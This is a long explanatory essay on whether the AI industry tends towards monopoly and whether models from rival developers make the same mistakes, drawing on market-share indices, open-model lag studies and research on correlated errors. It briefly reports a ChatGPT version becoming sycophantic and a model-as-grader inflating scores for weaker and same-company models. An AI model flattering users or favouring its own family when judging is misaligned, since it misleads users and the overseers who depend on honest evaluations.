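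Goldstein and Salib argue that data from user feedback has lost most of its importance. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress therefore depends on engineers who can build good problems and simulated workplaces. Training too much on what users like can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again, for instance if a model had to learn an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling someone what to do. Agents working in people's real accounts could supply similar data on office work.

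Products also differ. A programmer may prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. These differences weaken the price-war theory, which assumes identical models.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib think a little market power is useful. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on how innovation drives growth. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. A leading laboratory that earns high profits for a few months, until followers catch up, is close to that balance. On this view, governments should do nothing about market power in AI for now. Anyone who fears an AI race would see such rapid innovation as a danger, which Goldstein and Salib treat as a separate matter and set aside.

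Even if they are right, competition might not spread control very widely. In the essay's hypothetical 2045 economy, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps their profit margins at about 1%, so none has market power in the economist's sense. Yet the four would do 6% of the world's work, and the essay calls them "immensely powerful". Each may still decide what its model refuses to discuss, even if it cannot raise its prices.

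### What would prove either side wrong

The theory of natural monopoly predicts that developers will drop out as training becomes more expensive. The theory would be doubtful if several independent companies stayed near the frontier for years, each covering its own costs, while training kept getting more expensive. Goldstein and Salib would be wrong if followers fell further behind with each generation, if a leader could raise prices for a year without losing customers, or if the assistant with the most users kept improving faster than rivals with equally good engineers and equal computing power.

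Falling prices reveal little about whether the market tends towards monopoly. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and only $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released in August 2025. But companies in a natural monopoly may also compete hard at first, because each hopes to be the one that survives. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* interprets this year's discounts, some as large as 75%, as a bet that the winner will later collect monopoly profits. How far other developers' models lag behind the best ones is a better test, because a developer cannot catch up just by selling at a loss.

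### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of firms' squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, in this case 3.3. Since 2023, US competition agencies have treated a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold was previously 2,500.

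Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry, using figures as of July 2026. Model usage scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the threshold. Scores were much higher further down the supply chain. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, scored 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of the finest circuits, scored 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

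A monopoly in packaging need not cause a monopoly in models, since TSMC's output goes to many developers. But when chips are scarce, the companies that can outbid the others could get ahead, even if nothing about models themselves favoured a single firm.

Akimitsu also shows why losing an input can matter more than paying extra for it. If an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price adds about *θ* × 1% to that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a large rise in its price would hardly affect the chip's. But a manufacturer that needs gallium cannot make its chips without it. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

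### Two measurements of the model market

The HHI of 1,150 suggests a healthy market, equivalent to one with nearly nine equal firms. But a much-quoted estimate by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, suggests that three companies hold 88% of the US business market for model APIs, the connections through which a company's software sends questions to a model. They put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. These three shares alone give an HHI of 2,770, which suggests a much more concentrated market.

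| What the index covers | HHI | Equivalent in equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| US businesses' spending on model APIs, late 2025 | At least 2,770 | At most 3.6 |
| Frontier models released in 2026, to July, by developer's country | About 5,539 | 1.8 |
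| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | About 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu's figure for usage comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. The largest provider had 19% of the traffic. People who use OpenRouter want to switch models easily, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap or unfamiliar one. The data also leave out customers who buy directly from a developer, such as a bank that buys from Anthropic.

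The 88% comes from a survey in which about 500 decision-makers at US companies told the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures how they divided their work among models. Menlo weighted the answers by each company's scale to approximate spending. Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025), which is a reason for caution about its finding that Anthropic has the largest share. But moving some of Anthropic's share to OpenAI or Google would leave the 88% unchanged, and the HHI would still be at least 2,581.

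The two figures therefore cover different groups at different times, and one measures usage while the other measures money. Langfuse (2025), which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, found in September 2025 that only 7.3% of its customers' usage went to Anthropic, which had 40% of the market in the Menlo survey.

For competition policy, the relevant market is the set of products a buyer could switch to. A start-up willing to run Chinese models has a wide choice, while an American hospital whose lawyers rule them out, and that has no engineers to run a model itself, has three main suppliers. For pluralism, usage is a better guide to whose models influence people, and spending is a better guide to who can afford to train the next frontier model.

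The index also does not measure turnover. According to Tully and colleagues, OpenAI had 50% of business spending in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an HHI of at least 2,693. Two years later the HHI was much the same, but OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic had more than tripled its own. Between those dates, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller survey, put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%, for an HHI of at least 2,130. A market whose leader can lose nearly half its share in two years is not yet a monopoly in any useful sense, even if only three firms matter in it.

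Counting countries gives a less comfortable picture. By developer the release of frontier models is very dispersed, although that count treats a model with a billion users and one with a thousand alike. By country it has become much more concentrated since 2023, when the HHI was 2,977, because American and Chinese organisations now release nearly all of these models. Twenty developers in two countries can compete fiercely on price and still all answer to one of two governments. (The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models, so it could change.)

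### How far behind the open models are

Goldstein and Salib's argument depends heavily on fast following, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is its most direct test. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average gap was four months. Another Epoch AI page gives an average of three months.

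Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure for the lag, about 4.4 months, from METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete half the time. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models it was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. That is unlikely to happen so neatly, because copying lets a developer catch up with its rivals but not overtake them.

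HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a comparison based on release dates that the researcher Sebastian Raschka published in December 2026. For each major open-weight model, Raschka calculated how much earlier a closed model had first matched its score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |
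| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December. By then it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The lags in the table have not tended to lengthen since 2024, even though frontier training has become far more expensive. So far, this evidence favours Goldstein and Salib.

The true gap may be larger than these averages. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. In the newsletter Interconnects, a researcher who builds open models at the institute Ai2 argues that an average can hide one ability on which a model does much worse. In Mozilla's own figures, for example,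 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41% when models had to find several facts scattered through a very long text. On professional work, the leading closed model scored 92 Elo points above Kimi K3, which on the usual formula means that graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time.

An organisation may be able to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI processors. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor was 23 points below. A school with one machine is therefore much more than four months behind the frontier.

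### Many users and little revenue

Developers use open models heavily. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google in the number of requests, the first time an open model had led. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its survey also found that developers got them into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Those who gave up on open models mostly blamed the work of running them.

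Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux Foundation, reports that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models were handling nearly a third of the tokens there by late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The periods do not match exactly, but the figures imply that closed models earned roughly twelve times as much per token as open ones.

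Open models' share of usage has since risen. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, according to Akimitsu. Open models' share of revenue may have risen too, but because they are cheap, they would have to process far more text than closed models to earn as much.

Fast following is therefore an effective limit on prices. A closed company can charge a premium only for what its newest models do better, because a cheap open model will soon do the rest. It is less clear whether followers can cover their costs. Some developers release weights for reasons other than income from the model, as Meta did to weaken its rivals, and they could stop when those reasons change. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. If followers need more income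 than their current prices bring in, the leaders will be able to charge more.

### Agents that are hard to leave

The figures on turnover support Naam's claim that switching is cheap, at least for businesses, which have moved large amounts of work from one developer to another in a couple of years. Personal agents may be different. An assistant that only answers questions is easy to replace, but an agent may know its user's habits and have access to their bank, calendar and email. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European office, argues that such an agent is much harder to leave. He suggests in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that developers want agents for this reason, since their models have become interchangeable for most tasks.

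What an agent learns about one person can lock that person in even if it does nothing to improve the model for anyone else. This kind of lock-in does not depend on the old argument about data, and it would remain even if Goldstein and Salib are right about training.

Close competition between models can make people less likely to switch. Suppose a rival's agent would save someone half an hour a month, but moving to it would take ten hours of reconnecting accounts and explaining preferences. It would take twenty months to recover that time. If the rival will stay ahead for only four months, switching saves two hours and takes ten, so it makes sense to stay. When leads are small and brief, the company that signed people up first can keep them without having the best model.

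The largest companies also have an advantage in signing up users. Google offers Gemini through Android and its search engine, Meta offers Muse through WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft offers Copilot through Office. Von Thun adds that these companies restrict rivals' access to their services and buy potential challengers. A start-up with a better agent may therefore be unable to read its customers' messages.

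He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, and at least six large companies have launched one. Lock-in has also failed before. Goldstein and Salib recall how quickly MySpace collapsed when Facebook arrived, even though users risked losing touch with friends by leaving. Agents might also make switching easier. If a new agent could read the old one's records and reconnect the accounts by itself, switching might take ten minutes instead of ten hours. The owner of the old agent would have to allow this, and it has a strong incentive to refuse unless the law requires it to agree. A later section covers that legal remedy.

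### A bust that leaves fewer firms

Competition could also end if funding runs out. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler, 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune, and at its height took nearly 5% of national income.

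The dot-com crash of 2000 is a more recent case. Chi Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, worked for a telecoms equipment company that failed after the crash. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Onwurah (2026) recalls that most companies disappeared, but a few with plenty of cash, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, bought would-be rivals and grew into today's giants. Suppliers had lent customers the money to buy their products, so one failure led to others. She sees the same circular finance now. Microsoft, for example, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and also sells it cloud services.

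When firms with shares of *a*% and *b*% merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. In the market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI would rise by 800, from 3,000 to 3,800, if the largest firm bought the smallest, but by only 400 if the two smallest merged. A bust makes it more likely that large firms will buy small ones, because the firms in trouble are mostly small and the buyers with cash are mostly large.

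A large company may not need to buy a smaller one. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) describes deals in which the large company instead licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders, which helps it avoid a merger review. Microsoft made such a deal in 2024 with Inflection, one of the challengers that had seemed ready to disrupt the market a year earlier. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI for $2.7 billion. These deals happened during a boom, and start-ups would have much less bargaining power in a crash.

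Investors have already become nervous. In November 2026 *After the Bubble Bursts*, by the economist Paul Krugman, reported that shares in the biggest cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. Krugman did not claim to know whether this was the turning point. The cloud companies would lose money in a crash too, but the AI Now Institute argues that they can bear losses that would put a start-up out of business. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because they depend on outside money to keep training. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google took them over, the companies that own the data centres would also own the leading models.

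The dot-com crash is a mixed precedent, however. Google and Amazon were young companies in 2000, and Facebook did not exist until 2004, so the crash did not simply protect the firms already on top. Some newcomers also benefited from the cables that bankrupt companies had laid. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* doubts that an AI bust would spread benefits as widely, because the owners of the infrastructure are in a stronger position this time. It suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after a bust. Anyone with the hardware could keep running Kimi K3.1 Pro even if Moonshot went bankrupt. But somebody would have to pay for its successor. If nobody did, and even one closed laboratory kept improving its models, a three-month lag would grow to fifteen months within a year.

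## Whether models from different companies differ

Even in a market with many developers, people can't get a right answer by switching models if all the models fail on the same questions. Three models that each get 5% of medical questions wrong would all be wrong on only 1 question in 8,000 if their mistakes were independent, but on 1 in 20 if they always failed together. In the second case, a patient who asks all three learns nothing from the second and third. Real models are somewhere in between. The more their mistakes overlap, the less extra developers protect against harms that occur only when every developer fails, and the less useful one company's AI is for checking another's.

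### A better tool that makes hiring worse

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own evaluators or with an algorithm that both can buy. The rankings are independent if both firms use their own evaluators and identical if both buy the algorithm. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the candidate it ranked highest among those still available.

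Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are interchangeable. A firm's own evaluators put her first 60% of the time and otherwise overlook her. The algorithm puts her first 80% of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, the one that hires first gets her 60% of the time. The one that hires second gets her only if the first overlooked her, which gives 40% × 60% = 24%. The average is 42%. The same reasoning gives a firm's chance of hiring her in the other cases:

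| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, down from 42% when the firms used separate teams of evaluators. The chance that both miss her rises from 16% to 20%.

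In this example, the problem disappears once the algorithm is right more than 84% of the time, because one very good ranking then beats two independent mediocre ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off, provided that ranking errors meet certain ordinary conditions. One of these conditions implies that a committee with two posts to fill should hire its first choice and then rank the remaining candidates afresh, instead of hiring the runner-up.

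This result doesn't depend on a shock, whereas older warnings about monoculture were mostly about shocks, such as a disease destroying a crop. Later work makes the result look less alarming. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that outcomes improve drastically when firms take their rivals' behaviour into account instead of simply following the shared ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

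### Shared parts

Competing firms often use systems that are similar without being identical. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if decision-makers build their systems from the same data or the same base model, they will tend to fail the same people. When every decision-maker fails the same person, the paper counts a systemic failure. It measures homogenization as

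*H* = (observed rate of systemic failure) / (rate expected if failures were independent).

If two screening tools each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, they would both reject the same 4% by chance alone. If they both reject the same 10%, *H* is 10/4, or 2.5.

Sharing training data reliably raised *H* on three datasets for testing fairness. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a simple layer on top of an unchanged base model than when they fine-tuned the model itself. This somewhat supports Barnett's hope that fine-tuning can make products built on the same model differ, although the base models tested were far smaller than today's.

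People also share prejudices, but to different degrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant can escape much of that bias by applying elsewhere. That helps less if many firms buy the same tool. About 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, were using HireVue's hiring software.

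*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains how training on the same data leads models to make the same mistakes. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 1 in 1,000 applicants, and a training set covers 1,000 people. The chance that it includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Twenty employers who all train on that dataset may then all reject the group, because the data contains no evidence that its members are qualified. If each employer had instead collected its own data on 1,000 people, the chance that all twenty datasets missed the group would be about 1 in 500 million.

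Training twenty separate models on the same dataset would not fix this. It helps only when a mistake comes from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Collecting more shared data helps, but it would take nearly five times as much data to bring the 37% down to 1%.

### Wrong in the same way

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so the hypothesis predicts that they will fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

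| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

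Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy often mattered more. On HELM, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by more than 13 points. On Hugging Face the effects were closer, at about 7 points for sharing a company and 5 for accuracy. A customer who buys the best model from each of two companies therefore gets less independence than they might expect from two different brands.

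Some similarities were hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A buyer who picked those two for variety would have had no way of knowing how similar their errors were.

Correlated errors also weaken AI oversight. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. It inflated scores especially for models from its own company.

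### Twenty employers

Kim and colleagues also tested how correlation affects job applicants. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In the simplest simulation, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest.

If the firms chose independently, an applicant would miss out at one firm with probability 0.75 and at all twenty with probability

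0.75²⁰ = 0.3%.

If all twenty firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75% everywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The chance of being rejected in *k* independent applications is 0.75ᵏ, which equals 0.20 when *k* = 5.6, so twenty applications gave about the same chance of an interview as five or six independent ones. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, though far less than one would expect from the number of models.

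The 0.3% describes firms that choose at random, so it is not a target. Twenty perfect employers would all interview the same best quarter of applicants and would also leave 75% without an interview. The simulation measures agreement, and some of the people it excluded were surely wrong for the job. For better evidence of shared mistakes, the researchers rated 450 combinations of CV and job by hand and compared each model's ratings with the human ones. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern.

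### What applicants gain from monoculture

If twenty firms all want to hire the same woman, she can accept only one offer, and the other nineteen move down their lists to fill their posts. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this with many firms and a fixed number of posts. In the model, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms share an algorithm or judge independently.

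Monoculture even helps applicants on average in this model. Anyone who scores above the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm and takes the one they like best. When firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one lucky assessment to get a job, but it is often not at the firm they wanted.

Sharing a model hurts the firms and some of the best applicants. With many independent firms, a strong applicant is very unlikely to be underrated everywhere, so if very large errors are rare, the market hires almost exactly the best people even though each firm's judgment is poor. Under monoculture, one bad assessment shuts a strong applicant out of every firm, and a weaker applicant gets the job.

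Kim and colleagues found much the same with real CVs when they gave each of 30 firms one post to fill. When all the firms used one model, applicants got jobs they liked better, and people who could not send many applications were at less of a disadvantage. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made getting a job about seven times as likely when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. The firms did best when each used a recent model from one of the five companies, rather than when they used the most varied selection, so accuracy helped them more than variety.

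These findings give good reason to doubt that monoculture must be bad for applicants in general, but they are less reassuring for a person whom the shared tool misjudges. Peng and Garg's model covers a single round of hiring, and if the same tool screens her application next year, she may be rejected again for the same reason. Peng and Garg also set aside the risk that one tool could spread a racial or social bias through a whole market.

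### Questions with no right answer

Many people use AI for writing and ideas, where requests often have no single correct answer but different models can still respond alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and described 25 of them in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The 25 models' 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main groups. The larger group compared time to a river, and the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

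To compare answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies in two countries, scored 81%. They used several identical phrases to advertise the same range of phone cases.

Random pairs of answers scored only 10% to 20%, but most of these pairs were answers to different requests. Two answers to the same request, such as two advertisements for a phone case, will be somewhat alike whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues accept that random pairs are not a fair baseline. A better baseline would be how similar people's answers are when they do the same task.

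Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) make such a comparison in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*. They work for Glasp, a service whose users highlight passages on web pages for their own purposes. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in 120 of these pages by importance. On a typical page of 70 sentences, each reader or model picks 14. Two readers share about 4 of their picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share nearly 9. Some overlap is inevitable because readers and models all favour sentences of certain lengths and in certain positions. Beyond that overlap, the readers share 0.6 sentences and the models 2.8. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other twice as much as the older GPT-4o agreed with itself when asked again.

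Those two models are unusually similar. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. Agreement between models seems to be growing, since pairs of 2024 models agreed 1.4 times as much as readers and pairs of 2026 models agreed 4.4 times as much. But the newer models in the sample were also larger and more often closed, so the increase may not be due to their age.

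The size of the gap between models and readers depends on the method. Only the models were given an instruction. They also ranked every sentence, whereas the researchers had to sample at random from readers who had highlighted too many. When the researchers sampled from the models' choices in the same way, the gap halved. Two leading assistants still pick out the same parts of an article much more often than two readers do, which counts against LeCun's argument that people need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers.

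### How many opinions three models are worth

Averaging people's election forecasts helps because some guess too high and others too low. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether AI models' errors also cancel out. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

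A short formula converts a correlation into a number of independent opinions. Suppose *n* forecasters have errors of equal variance *σ*², and each pair has the correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

For *m* independent forecasters it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, *m* is 3/2.54, or about 1.2, so asking all three is hardly better than asking one. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters. Adding more models helps little, because *m* can never exceed 1/*ρ*. That limit is about 1.3 for the models and 5 for the people.

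*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for rough numerical estimates, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports them for models that judge which of two answers is better.

| Source | Models | Error correlation | Number of models | Worth in independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
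| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Small models | 0.59 | 15 | 1.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Frontier models | 0.44 | 6 | 1.9 |

Frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other (0.42) as different versions of Google's Gemini were (0.40). But the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Someone who already uses one leading closed model would therefore get a much more independent second judgment from an open-weight model than from another leading closed one. The added independence did not always make the majority vote more accurate, probably because weaker judges can outvote better ones.

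### Hard questions or shared flaws

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common as forecasters. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give an event a 30% chance. Both will have an error of −0.7 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly although neither made a mistake. Some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. But not all of it does, because Metaculus's human forecasts had only about half the average squared error of the models, and all three models leaned towards "yes".

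*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar objection to the leaderboard studies. The objection carries extra weight because Garg and Raghavan had each worked on earlier research that warned about monoculture. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 20% × 20% = 4% of the questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model fails, and each model independently fails 40% of the other half. Both are then wrong on ½ × 40% × 40% = 8% of all the questions, which is twice the overlap even though the models share no flaw.

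To allow for this, they estimated the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the question is, *aᵢ* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Once they included *dᵢ*, much of the correlation on both leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

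That is not conclusive, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the calculation attributes the shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues compared OpenAI's models only with each other, the models appeared unrelated. Their similarity emerged only after the comparison included models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when it is most complete. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

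They reach no conclusion about HELM. On Hugging Face, they conclude that some monoculture is real, because the models grouped by developer and base model, not by strengths in particular subjects.

When models fail on the same questions, someone who consults three of them gains little from the second and third opinions, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal for policy, however, because funding another developer could help if the failures come from training methods and the new developer uses different ones. It will not help if the questions are hard for everyone.

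### Newer models

The best-known studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, but later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten benchmarks. It adjusted for some wrong answers being likely choices for any model, but did not fully adjust for differences in question difficulty.

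The researchers wanted to predict which models would fail together from samples of unrelated writing. Their method uses file compression. If two texts share patterns, they can be compressed into less space together than separately. They also shuffled each text and measured it again to subtract similarities that came only from how often each character appeared.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure scored 0.167 for failing together, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086, still above chance. The correlation between structural difference and shared failure was modest, at −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning predicted almost none of the shared failure, with pairs at the two extremes scoring 0.141 and 0.139. Two assistants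 can therefore give quite different answers to an open-ended question and still be wrong about the same facts, so the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured poorly predicts shared failure.

Looking only at correlations between pairs of models can also make a group seem safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, examines how often every model fails at once. In one test, all fifteen frontier models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. If each had independently got 30% of the questions wrong, this would happen about once in 70 million questions. Even a calculation that allowed for the correlations between pairs predicted far fewer of these shared failures than occurred, and the gap remained when the test included only one model from each company. The exact size of the gap is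 uncertain because there were only 16 such questions. But for harms that need every developer to fail, the figure that matters is how often all the models fail together, which the formula for independent opinions does not capture.

Some models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models strayed from the desired response on 62 tasks. Eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, and neither was close to the other eight. Claude and Gemini were the two best performers, so they had fewer lapses to compare. The same two companies' models looked much more alike in other studies. Their forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74 in Spiro's study, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most similar pair from different companies in Nakayashiki and Watanabe's.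 Whether two models are independent depends on the task, so a buyer has to test them on the job they will do.

### Why models converge

Shared training data is the most obvious cause. Every large developer trains on much of the public internet, including its errors and common opinions. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters were too confident or too cautious on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests the models learned the pattern from people, although the comparison covers only five topics. Spiro found no sign that the models have since changed human forecasts on Metaculus, but the test was too weak to detect a small effect.

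Developers also train in similar ways. Nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer, and reward their models for answers that human raters like. Raters at different companies probably like similar things. National rivalry does not seem to offset these similarities. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country.

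Distillation is the cause of similarity between models with the clearest experimental support. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a small Alibaba model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using software tools. On one measure, the small model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek's R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Supporters of pluralism face a conflict over distillation. The Open Weights letter defends distillation, which helps smaller developers keep up with the leaders. But if those developers catch up by copying, each new competitor may add less variety than the last. The low correlation between frontier and open-weight judges suggests that copying has not yet erased the differences between models. No study has measured how much of the overall similarity comes from distillation and how much from shared data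 or training methods.

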